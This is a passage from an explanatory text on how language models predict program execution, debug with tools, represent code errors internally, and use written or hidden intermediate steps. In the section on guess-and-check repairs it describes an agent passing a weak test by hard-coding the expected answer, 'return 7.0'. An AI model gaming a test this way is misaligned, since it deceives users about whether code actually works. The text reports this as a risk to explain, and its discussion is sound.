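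Meta's Code World Model, from 2025, was the first openly available language model trained on such traces at a large scale. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026), it has 32 billion parameters, and its traces came from more than 120 million Python functions, along with software projects and solutions to programming contests. Unlike the Karel network, which had to infer the robot's intermediate positions, the Code World Model was trained on text that includes the intermediate states, and it writes them out when it predicts a run.

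*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined where the model goes wrong. The model predicted the correct output 85.0% of the time on CruxEval, a set of 800 short Python functions, and 91.4% of the time on programs from HumanEval. Some failures occurred because writing out every variable after every line uses so many tokens that a long loop can reach the token limit before the program finishes.

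Text values were harder to predict, making up 46% of the correct outputs on CruxEval but 73% of the wrong predictions. Rahmani blames tokenization. The separator "-." is one token when it stands alone, but the tokenizer divides "a-.-.b" differently, so that token never appears there. A model asked to split the text at "-." therefore has no matching token to find.

In a controlled test that supports this, Rahmani nested simple functions up to five deep. With numbers, lists and other non-text values, the model got all 70 programs right. With text, it got 75% right at a depth of two and 25% at a depth of five. It was right about 95% of the time on individual text functions, so if errors were independent, it should get five in a row right about 79% of the time. Each step evidently makes the next one harder, perhaps because the strings become stranger.

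Rahmani's last test covered long runs of programs that only shuffled the values of five variables, up to 128 times. The Code World Model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, and GPT-5 also became less accurate as the programs got longer. The Code World Model usually applied each command correctly. The failures began when it wrote down a command that the program did not contain, which made everything after that wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, the model was still 90% accurate after 128 steps. In `average_of_last`, the equivalent mistake would be applying `range` correctly but to a miscopied bound.

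Programmers seldom step through every line, so Beck and colleagues built a neural debugger that can skip ahead. It is a language model that predicts what a debugger would show. A user or another model can ask for the state inside a function, after it returns, or at a chosen line. With a breakpoint on `return total / n`, the model should report that `total` is 6 without writing out each step of the loop. The 32-billion-parameter version predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time across the main debugger commands and scored 83.2% on CruxEval outputs.

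The neural debugger can also run backwards, from a state to a plausible earlier one. Debugging often goes in this direction, because the user starts from a wrong result and wants to know how the program got there. Running backwards is harder because many inputs can lead to the same output. The same model scored 66.5% on the CruxEval task of finding an input that produces a given output.

Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, provide the clearest before-and-after comparison. They used another model to turn recorded traces into plain-language explanations, and threw out any whose final output didn't match the real one. Adding about 80 million of these explanations to the training data raised a 7-billion-parameter model's CruxEval score from 48.5% to 75.5%, and a 3-billion-parameter model's from 37.5% to 68.0%. The advantage was smaller after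 RLVR on predicting outputs, but the larger model still scored 79.7% on outputs of contest programs when its training had included the explanations, compared with 75.7% when it hadn't.

Maimon and colleagues then used this skill to choose between programs. A model wrote several solutions to a contest problem, predicted what each would output on the sample tests, and submitted the one with the most predicted passes. This raised the share of correct submissions by up to 5.5 percentage points, although the model had already seen the same tests when it wrote the solutions. In the version where the model also repairs its code, it doesn't have access to the expected answer when it predicts an output. Otherwise it might repeat that answer instead of working out what the code does, as it might when a user writes "I expected 7.0" in a prompt.

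These results fit with what Cook and colleagues found, that source code alone teaches a model little about running it. Records of execution teach much more. They don't make the model an interpreter, though. Gupta and colleagues built a test of 1,050 traces in 14 languages, choosing the ones that smaller models found hardest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, reproduced only 5.6% of them exactly. Exact match is a severe standard when a trace can have up to 300 lines and a single slip counts as failure. On the short CruxEval functions, recent reasoning models predict 93 to 98% of outputs, compared with 46 to 81% for earlier models, according to Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*

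### Running the code while answering

In use, an assistant often doesn't need to simulate a program because it can run it. It does this as an agent, which is a model connected to software that carries out its commands. The model writes a command as ordinary text, the software executes it and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. For example, an agent can run the user's call to `average_of_last` and get 3.0, then add a line that prints `i` and get only a 2. The next token then depends on a fact about this program that neither the training text nor the user supplied.

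*ChatDBG* (Levin, van Kempen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such session. A student's program should have produced five statistics, one for each random resample of coloured marbles, but a check on their number failed. The user asked why there weren't five. The model, from the GPT-4 generation, had the debugger print the count, which was 150, and then looked up the function meant to calculate the proportion of blue marbles. That function returned the whole sample unchanged. The model's diagnosis was that each resample was adding all its marbles to the list instead of one number, and it proposed a correct replacement.

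On Python programs written by students, one question to ChatDBG led to a usable fix 67% of the time, and a second question raised this to 85%. ChatDBG diagnosed nearly twice as many errors as a version that was given some information about the failed program at the start but could not use the debugger to get more.

The marble session looks like diagnosis because each command follows from the last result. But an agent can reach a working program in a much cruder way. Suppose a model has no idea what is wrong and each of its edits has a 20% chance of being right. With a test to check them, the chance that at least one of ten independent edits passes is

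1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

The model would need five tries on average. A user who sees only the final edit and a confident explanation can't tell this from a correct diagnosis on the first attempt. For an off-by-one error, even a script with no language model that changed one number or operator at a time might soon find the fix.

Real attempts aren't independent, though, so repeated tries can solve far fewer problems than independent ones would. If the 10.3% success rate in the study by Zhang and colleagues had applied equally to every problem, 16 tries would have solved about 82% of them, but the base model solved 31%. It had a fair chance on some problems and almost none on others, where repeated tries help little. A model that has misread a bug may likewise produce ten variations on one wrong idea. Reading the error message can help it abandon that idea, so feedback can improve guesses as well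 as filter them.

The result also depends on the test. If the only test is the user's own example, hard-coding the expected answer with `return 7.0` passes. An agent that keeps trying until something passes is more likely to find such a false repair than one that stops after a single attempt, because each attempt is another chance for a wrong repair to pass the weak test.

### When nothing outside the model says it is wrong

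Without a test, a model has only its own text to go on. Maimon and colleagues cite studies from 2024 in which early models often failed to simulate code faithfully, or to identify and explain errors in their own code.

Making a model reconsider can lower its accuracy. Trained reasoning models often write "Wait" before they check a step, so Zhang and colleagues inserted the word into the base model's solutions by fixed rules. One rule inserted it after a formula whenever the model was about to start a new section, and accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Under another rule, all 282 solutions that received six or more insertions were wrong. The trained model wrote the word 5.7 times per solution on average, so its advantage seems to lie in where it stops to check and what it does next.

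Training can replace some of the feedback a model would get from running its program. Maimon and colleagues had models write a program, predict its output on the sample tests, compare that with the expected output and revise the program if the two differed. This helped in every setting they tried, and using real execution instead of predictions was only slightly better. However, the models could do this only after training on tens of millions of descriptions of real runs.

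### Debuggers that hurt and helped

Access to a running program has not always improved a model's repairs. Experiments have tested this with pdb, Python's standard debugger, which pauses a program and shows its variables. In one, summarised by Daxerer and colleagues, models worked on faults from real software projects in debug-gym, a 2025 test environment. Adding pdb lowered the repair rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini but raised those of reasoning models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

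The second, *InspectCoder* (2025), placed a layer of software between the model and pdb to keep track of the program's state. Without this layer, the model had to operate pdb directly, and its repair success dropped from 67.9% to 25.7%. Debugger sessions are long, and each command depends on where the program has paused, so a model that loses track fills its context with useless output. Runtime information therefore helps only if the model can request the right piece and interpret it, skills it doesn't need when it guesses blindly and checks each guess against a test.

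Christoph Daxerer's 2026 master's thesis tested newer models on 16 programs from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Daxerer changed the programs' names and structure so that they looked less like the familiar solutions. Giving the models the option to run and debug the code raised Qwen 3.6's share of successful repairs from 78.0% to 94.8%, but GPT-5.4's only from 91.3% to 91.7%.

The tools removed about three quarters of Qwen 3.6's failures and brought it level with GPT-5.4, or slightly ahead. Obfuscation had hurt Qwen 3.6 much more than GPT-5.4, so running the code seems to have made up for what the model could no longer recognise or trace by reading. GPT-5.4 still failed on more than 8% of its repairs with the tools, probably for some reason other than a lack of runtime information. With only 16 programs, one unusual case can shift these percentages by several points.

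The comparison with and without tools also limits how much guessing and checking can explain. GPT-5.4 made more than nine in ten of its repairs without running anything. In an October 2026 experiment by Daxerer and colleagues, newer models located nearly every fault in short programs from the source code alone, without a test to check their guesses against.

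## What happens inside the model when it meets a bug

A model that locates a fault from source code alone must do some of the work in the activations it computes before each token. Jin and Rinard trained probes that could read a robot's position from such activations. But a probe finds only what researchers train it to find, and it can succeed even if the model never uses the information. With other methods, researchers can search the activations without deciding beforehand what to look for. They can then change one part of an activation and check whether the reply changes.

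### Splitting an activation into features

An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, and researchers have usually found the individual numbers hard to interpret. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from two hypotheses. The first is that a network represents a concept as a direction, which is a particular pattern across many of the numbers. The second is that a network represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. If both are right, each activation is roughly a sum of a few directions from a very large set.

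A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns such a list. For an activation x, it computes a strength f for each feature and then tries to rebuild x from the features' directions d:

f_i = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + ...

Here w, b, c and d are numbers that the autoencoder learns. Training lowers the sum of two terms:

|x − x̂|² + λ (f_1 |d_1| + f_2 |d_2| + ...)

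The first term measures how much the rebuilt activation differs from the real one. The second grows with the number and strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length one. The autoencoder could rebuild the activation exactly with strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two directions, which add up to 7. It could also use (0.6, 0.8) alone with a strength of 5, which the second term favours because the total is lower.

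Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token. The activations rebuilt from these features captured at least 65% of the variation in the real ones, so the features may miss up to 35% of that variation.

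Nobody chooses the features' meanings in advance. Researchers look at the passages where a feature is most active, propose a meaning and test it on new text. They test whether the feature affects the output by steering it, which means holding its strength at a chosen value while the model runs.

### A feature for errors in code

One feature in the smallest autoencoder responds to mistakes in programs. Templeton and colleagues tested it on a Python function that takes two arguments, `left` and `right`, but returns `left + rihgt`. The feature was active almost continuously from the misspelled name onwards. It also responded to the same mistake in C and in Scheme, which looks quite different from Python. It did not respond when someone asking for walking directions wrote "turn rihgt", so it isn't a general typo detector.

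The feature also responds to coding errors other than typos. It was active on `1 / 0` and, in other tests, on programs that wrote past the end of an array, added a string to a number or asserted that 1 equals 2. It was also active when a function that prints a message n times was called with n set to −1. Python runs this without an error and prints nothing, because `range(-1)` is empty. The feature seems to track code that looks mistaken, whether or not the program would crash. That could help with a bug like the one in `average_of_last`, which raises no error, but it could also produce false alarms.

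Steering the feature changed what the model wrote. The researchers gave the model a correct version of the function and a call to `add(1, 2)`, then held the feature at three times its highest observed value. The model continued with an error report stating that Python cannot add two integers. When they gave it the misspelled version and held the feature at minus five times its maximum, the model wrote 3, the result the correct function would have returned. When they also added one more input prompt at the end of the text, the model instead rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. Templeton and colleagues note that this last effect depends on the details of the prompt.

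So later layers use this direction when they predict what follows a piece of code. The invented error report also shows how easily a model can give a specific but false explanation once something inside it registers an error. A user who saw only that reply might well mistake it for a diagnosis.

The experiment is less informative about how much the feature matters in ordinary use. The autoencoder's formula doesn't allow a feature's strength to be negative, so setting it to minus five times the maximum puts the network into a state it would not normally reach. Templeton and colleagues also suspect that many other features represent other kinds of error. They say their set of features is incomplete and that they lack a rigorous way to check whether it faithfully captures the model's computation.

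### A feature for what a function does

To debug code, the model has to work out what the code does as well as detect that something is wrong. Another feature in the same autoencoder responds to functions that perform addition. It was active on the name `bar` when the program defined `bar` as adding two numbers, but not when `bar` multiplied them.

The feature was also active on a function that adds only by calling another function. Templeton and colleagues wrote two programs in which `foo` adds and `goo` multiplies. In one program `bar` calls `foo`, and in the other it calls `goo`. The feature was active on `bar` only when `bar` called `foo`. Since both programs contain the same plus sign and the same two helper functions, the feature can't depend just on which symbols are present.

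The researchers then asked the model for the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2. It normally answered 2 and explained the steps correctly. With the addition feature held at five times its maximum, it answered 3, which would be correct for addition, and said that the function returns the sum of its arguments.

This is closer to reasoning, as defined here, than the error feature is. The network represents what `foo` does as an intermediate result, and changing that representation changed the output in the expected way. However, the function is only one line long, and addition must be among the most common operations in the training text.

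### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how one intermediate result leads to the next in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. A single feature can't show this, so the paper used attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram of which features contributed to which others, and finally to the next token, for one prompt.

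To draw the graph, the researchers first replaced the model's feed-forward networks with a more readable substitute containing 30 million features. They kept the original attention weights for the prompt and added correction terms wherever the substitute's numbers differed from the original's. They could then calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one, remove minor contributions, and manually group features with related meanings.

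In the simplest example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answers "Austin", which it could have memorized as a word that often appears near "Dallas" and "capital". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". There was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

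A graph describes the substitute model, and the original might work differently, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened in the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features that make the model name a capital changed little. The model then named the capitals of other states. Next they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

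The swap is strong evidence that the answer depends on an intermediate result. If the model had only associated Dallas with Austin, there would be no obvious reason for inserting California to produce California's capital. Texas doesn't appear in the model's reply, so the model also took this step without any written reasoning.

Some of this internal work concerns words well beyond the next one. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active at the line break. Changing those features at that point changed how the second line ended. The researchers found such planned words in about half the poems they examined. An assistant could in principle settle on "the loop" the same way before writing that the division is fine, but the poems are not evidence that it does.

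Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are selected successes, which they present as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a measure of how common those mechanisms are. Even in these examples, they expect to have found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A two-step geography question is also much easier to trace than a loop in which each total depends on the one before.

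### An alarm that nearly always rings

Several studies have looked inside smaller open models for signs of bugs, where anyone can repeat the work. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, report a feature that reliably predicts incorrect code. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, short Python problems with three tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed all three.

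The researchers read the feature at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so there was no bug to detect. At best, the feature could predict that the model was about to fail, perhaps because the problem was difficult or unusual.

They scored the prediction with F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged programs that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong programs that the feature flags:

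F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The feature had a precision of 0.703, a recall of 0.985 and an F1 of 0.821. But the model solved 29.9% of the problems, so 70.1% of its programs were wrong. Flagging every program would give a precision of 0.701, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.824, slightly better than the feature's. By the reported figures, the feature flagged about 98% of all programs, including nearly all the correct ones.

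| What the feature should flag | Reported F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs, base model | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Wrong programs, post-trained model | 0.772 | 0.762 |
| Correct programs, base model | 0.504 | 0.460 |

Tahimic and Cheng report a score of 0.821 for the feature that detects wrong programs and 0.504 for the one that detects correct programs. They conclude that models represent incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but have no matching representation of correct code. The larger number of wrong programs explains the gap better. The feature for correct programs did better than the feature for wrong ones when each was compared with flagging every program.

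Another of their measures, AUROC, doesn't depend on how many programs are wrong. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. Both features scored about 0.6. The activations contain some information about coming failure, but much less than "reliable" suggests. Bangera and Gupta's probes did clearly better on a similar scale, but they read activations after a mistake had already appeared in the text.

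Tahimic and Cheng also steered the model with a different feature, one that was active more often before correct programs. This fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 programs, it would fix about 28 and break about 44. They suggest steering only when the alarm predicts an error, but an alarm that flags 98% of programs would exclude very few correct ones from steering.

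The researchers then altered the network so that it could no longer write this feature's direction into its activations. This broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% when they did the same for an unrelated feature. But the broken outputs were often just comments or empty text. The model seems to need the direction to produce any code at all, so the direction probably does not represent correctness.

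A test on existing code comes closer to debugging. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) gave two small models the buggy and repaired versions of Java functions, then trained a simple classifier on sparse-autoencoder features to tell the versions apart. Half the functions contained a bug, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.67. The best F1 scores were 0.89 on recent bugs from public projects, 0.76 on the older Defects4J collection and 0.67 on bugs inserted by researchers.

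The 0.89 comes from only 90 bugs, with a fifth of them held back for testing, so a handful of functions could change it a lot. Repairs also tend to leave traces, such as an added condition, that a classifier could detect without representing what the function does. Melo and colleagues warn that their features may reflect such superficial patterns, because autoencoders find similarly interpretable features in untrained networks.

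*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such findings to a well-known neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found "activity" that predicted the people's emotions because they had not corrected for the number of statistical tests. According to Méloux and colleagues, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of random networks. An error feature is therefore more convincing if the same procedure fails to find one in an untrained network.

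### Computing a sum without checking it

A network can also contain the right result without using it to judge what it reads. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Validation Gap*, using four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They wrote short word problems with worked solutions, such as one in which Jane ends up with 5 + 8 apples, and asked the models whether each solution was valid.

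All four models could give the correct sum every time. They also often noticed when a solution contradicted itself, for example by stating that 5 + 8 = 16 and then that Jane has 13 apples. But they did badly when the solution repeated the mistake, stating that 5 + 8 = 16 and that Jane has 16 apples. The weakest model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, judged only 12.39% of these cases correctly. (To count as correct, it had to reject the faulty solution and also accept a sound version of it.)

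To find the cause, Bertolazzi and colleagues looked at attention heads, the units within each layer that compute separate sets of attention weights. Some heads in the lower and middle layers gave high weights when the digits of the sum matched the digits of the final answer. These "consistency heads" compare the two written numbers with each other, never with the true sum. The researchers copied the activations of six of them from a prompt with a visible mismatch into a prompt with the repeated mistake, and found that these six could largely control the model's verdict.

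A probe could read the true sum only from the higher layers, above the middle layers that did the checking. Information moves only upwards through the layers, even when attention carries it to a later token, so the middle layers could not use the sum. When the researchers added the activation from layer 22 to layer 1, accuracy on repeated mistakes rose by about 81 percentage points.

The same weakness would matter in a bug report. Suppose a comment in `average_of_last` gave `len(values) - 1` as the point where the loop should stop. The comment and the code would agree, so checking one against the other would not reveal the bug. However, Bertolazzi and colleagues tested only small models, and only on additions of two single digits. The version of Qwen trained for mathematics was already almost perfect on the simpler mistakes, while ordinary Qwen was right about 60% of the time, so training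 clearly affects some of this.

### Wrong lines and a repaired binary search

In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for errors while a model was writing code. They had a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model solve programming problems and drew an attribution graph for each line of code. They reduced each graph to statistics, such as how densely its features were connected and how much of the result came from parts the features couldn't explain. A classifier used these statistics to predict whether the line was wrong.

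The classifier's AUROC was 0.80 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and 0.68 for Java. The best alternatives, which used the model's output probabilities or simpler summaries of its activations, scored between 0.51 and 0.59. On Python programs of 30 lines, the classifier's score rose to nearly 0.92. But at a setting that caught 95% of the wrong Python lines, it also flagged 78% of the correct ones. GPT-4o labelled each line as correct or wrong, so some labels may be mistaken.

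A classifier trained on one language and tested on another scored only 0.53 to 0.62. That still beat a simple baseline, which He and colleagues see as evidence that the languages share some signals. The drop in score suggests that most of what the classifier learned was specific to one language. Anthropic's error feature, by contrast, responded to the same mistake in three languages.

In one case study, the model wrote a bug much like the one in `average_of_last`. It was writing a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the search range. It wrote `high = mid` where the code needed `high = mid - 1`, so the range could stop shrinking and the loop could run forever. The attribution graph pointed to a feature that He and colleagues interpret as a habit of greedy matching. When they set that feature to zero and ran the model again, it wrote `high = mid - 1`.

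The repair shows that a single feature can decide between a faulty boundary and a correct one, but not that the model had worked out where the loop should stop. Both lines are common in published binary searches, and which one is right depends on the rest of the program. Removing the feature may simply have made the other familiar version more probable. Testing this would require trying the same intervention on a program where `high = mid` is correct.

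### Individual neurons and larger models

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders partly because the network's own neurons seemed unreadable. Each neuron computes one number inside a feed-forward network, and many appeared to respond to several unrelated things. Several groups challenged this view in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the Dallas experiment in Llama 3.1 8B without any autoencoder or substitute model.

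Arora and colleagues traced the answer to 257 neurons and picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, including Dallas, Texas and "say a capital". Steering changed the model's top answer as expected for every group except the one for "state". By adjusting one neuron from the "say a capital" group, they could also make the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions. The Texas step has therefore been found in more than one company's model and by more than one method, although Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand.

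In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata goes further and argues that most neurons are readable in models with up to trillions of parameters. His Goodfire colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others followed with measurements on an open model with 35 billion parameters in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe each neuron they studied, and another model could use a neuron's description to predict with 95% accuracy whether it would respond to a passage. That test is easier than it sounds, because the comparison was with random text.

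*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons per token but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number grew about twentyfold. Tracing how a large model diagnoses a bug could therefore involve far more parts than the Dallas example, even if each part is readable.

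A neuron can also respond to unrelated texts but have the same effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that responds both to passages about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and to passages about the Gospel writer John. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. If a feature is named after the code that activates it, the name may not describe what the feature adds to the output.

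None of this work on neurons tested debugging, and the detailed studies of code errors used models far weaker than those of late 2026. Looking inside the newest models has become more important because they do more reasoning without writing it down. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted from trying to decompose whole networks to questions with a more immediate use in safety.

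### From an error signal to a diagnosis

For `average_of_last`, a feature that detects errors would at most separate faulty code from sound code and perhaps mark the faulty line. A diagnosis must also explain that the loop visits position 2 and never reaches position 3. A network could have a good error feature and still give the wrong reason, as Claude 3 Sonnet did when steering led it to report that Python can't add integers.

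The misspelled `rihgt` is also an easier case than the off-by-one bug. No earlier line defines that name, so comparing it with the surrounding text is enough to expose the error, much as the consistency heads compare digits. The expression `len(values) - 1` appears in many correct programs, and it is wrong here only because of how the function's purpose combines with the fact that `range` excludes its end. A model's response to `rihgt` is therefore weak evidence that it can find bugs like the off-by-one.

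The California swap suggests a better test. Researchers could record the activations that represent the loop's end in a correct version of the function, insert them while the model reads the faulty version, and ask the model what is wrong. If the diagnosis depends on where the loop stops, the model should report that the code is fine and predict an output of 7.0 instead of 3.0. If it still reports an off-by-one error, the diagnosis probably depends on how the code looks or how the question is worded. The experiment with the addition feature comes closest to this test, because the predicted output and the explanation both changed to match the altered representation.

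A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the autoencoder might have missed the relevant feature, or the model might not work out the stopping point while it reads the code. In the arithmetic experiment, the true sum appeared only in layers above the ones that do the checking, so those layers couldn't use it. If a model writes the sum out, it gets the sum back as an ordinary token, which enters at the first layer, below the checking layers.

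## What the written-out steps do

A chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer, could help with debugging simply because the model can reread its intermediate results. The evidence is much less favourable to the idea that this text also shows how the model found the bug.

### Tracing the loop in writing

Take the call to `average_of_last` with [2, 4, 6, 8] and n = 2. A model that works through it in writing might produce these steps:

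| Step the model writes | What the step uses |
|---|---|
| The list has 4 elements | The list |
| The first bound is 4 − 2 = 2 | The length and n |
| The second bound is 4 − 1 = 3 | The length |
| `range(2, 3)` contains only 2 | Both bounds |
| Position 2 holds 6, so the total is 6 | The range and the list |
| The function returns 6 / 2 = 3.0 | The total and n |
| The last two elements are at positions 2 and 3, so the loop misses one | The range, the length and the purpose of the function |

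Each written step takes one small calculation on values already in the text. Without these steps, the network has to finish all the calculations before the first word of its diagnosis. It can do many calculations side by side in the same layer, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a higher layer. If each dependent calculation takes ten layers, a network with 60 layers can follow a chain of six, and making the layers wider won't let it do a seventh. Writing down a result removes this limit because the network processes the new token from the first layer again.

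Writing out a step also commits the model to one value. If the network gives the second bound a 70% chance of being 3 and a 30% chance of being 4, the software draws one of them, and the later steps build on it. A wrong draw can make everything after it wrong, much as a miscopied command did in Rahmani's tests of the Code World Model.

There is some direct evidence that models use written values this way. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that an important function of these tokens is to store intermediate values, which behave like variables in a program. The experiments covered only two artificial tasks and one small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B.

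### How much intermediate tokens add in theory

Nearly all large language models are transformers. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024), a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are problems that split into many small calculations that a machine can finish in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input is. Theorists believe that some simple-sounding problems fall outside this class, such as working out the result of a long series of shuffles or checking whether a chain of links connects two points.

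Intermediate tokens change this, and the size of the change depends on how many the model may write:

| Tokens before the answer, for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more |
| About n | Also anything that requires tracking which of a fixed set of states a system is in |
| A fixed power of n | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of operations that is a fixed power of n |
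| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved the results for log n and n tokens. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) also credits them with the result for a fixed power of n. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the proofs typically have the transformer imitate a simpler machine. The written tokens record the machine's state and memory, and the network carries out one operation at a time. A written trace of a loop works similarly.

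These theorems are about inputs that can grow without limit, so they don't imply that a model needs written steps for a list of four numbers. It might not need them for a long list either, because a network can add many numbers in parallel. A program that keeps shuffling five variables, like those in Rahmani's test, is harder because each shuffle acts on the result of the previous one. The theorems also show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them.

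### Three claims about the steps

People often confuse three claims: that writing out steps improves a model's answers, that the content of the steps determines the answer, and that the steps describe how the model reached it. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a model could identify an off-by-one error before writing any steps, then write a correct trace of the loop that has no effect on its diagnosis.

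Reasoning, as defined here, requires the conclusion to depend on intermediate results. Those results can be in the text or inside the network, as Texas was when Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Reasoning doesn't require an accurate description of the process, although a user checking the diagnosis would want one.

Hardly anyone disputes that steps improve answers on difficult problems. The disagreement is about why.

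### Dots in place of words

Written-out steps may help because extra tokens give the network more computation, whatever the tokens are. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by replacing the chains of thought of a 175-billion-parameter assistant with rows of dots. Across eight multiple-choice tests, the dots never raised accuracy above what the model achieved by answering immediately.

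Pfau and colleagues then found a task where dots do help. The network had to decide whether a list contains three items whose digits in each column add up to a number ending in 0. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items qualify, since both columns add up to 10. The researchers trained small networks of 34 million parameters from scratch. On lists of 12 items, networks that answered immediately were right 66% of the time, which is close to guessing. With a row of dots before the answer, accuracy was 100%.

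Dots can help here because the work splits into independent parts. The network can add one pair of items at each dot and then look for a third item that completes any of the pairs. But every dot is the same token, so a dot can't carry a result back to the first layer. Informative tokens can, which lets the network do more steps in sequence. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer limited to dots stays within TC⁰, even with a very large number of them.

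The networks learned to use the dots only when their training text also included written solutions that split the task into independent pairs. Training on dots alone did not help. Adding written solutions in which each step depended on the one before also failed to help in nearly every run. Most human explanations have dependent steps like these, and Pfau and colleagues thought that the language models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit from filler.

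Newer models do gain from filler text. In December 2025, Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when filler such as "1 2 3" came before the answer. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* and found gains of up to 13 percentage points.

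One task was to count the variables that a short piece of code assigns. All 17 kinds of filler helped Qwen3-235B with this, but none helped it with nested arithmetic. In one multiplication test, filler still helped after the researchers had blocked the filler's access to the question, so not all of the gains came from hidden work on the question.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) has better evidence of hidden calculation. One task was to recall two facts and add the numbers. With 50 counting tokens as filler, Kimi K2's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 35.6%, and with 50 dots, DeepSeek V3's rose from 21.1% to 24.1%. The researchers then copied the keys and values that the network had stored at the filler positions for one question into another question. This swapped the answers, so the filler positions held results specific to the question.

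Current models can therefore do some of their work without writing it down. But these gains are modest, and Baherwani and colleagues note that filler can't match an ordinary chain of thought. So the content of the written steps must usually help too.

### Search records from the wrong maze

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, tested whether the written-out steps have to be about the problem. The researchers trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes. For the first set of networks, each training example had a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm called A* explored it, and a correct path. For a second set, the researchers shuffled the search records so that each maze came with a different maze's record. A third set was trained only on mazes and paths.

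On one type of maze, the networks trained without records solved 10.0% of new examples. Those trained on the correct records solved 79.9%, and those trained on the shuffled records solved 83.3%. On another type, which allows loops, the networks trained on the correct records solved 56.2%, and those trained on the shuffled records solved 89.1%. None of the search records that these networks wrote was valid for the maze they were given.

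This shows that intermediate text can improve answers even when it isn't about the problem, though it's less clear how. The researchers suggest that a consistent pattern matters more than a meaningful one, because accuracy dipped when they shuffled only some of the records. The text might also let the network do more calculation before it answers, as dots do.

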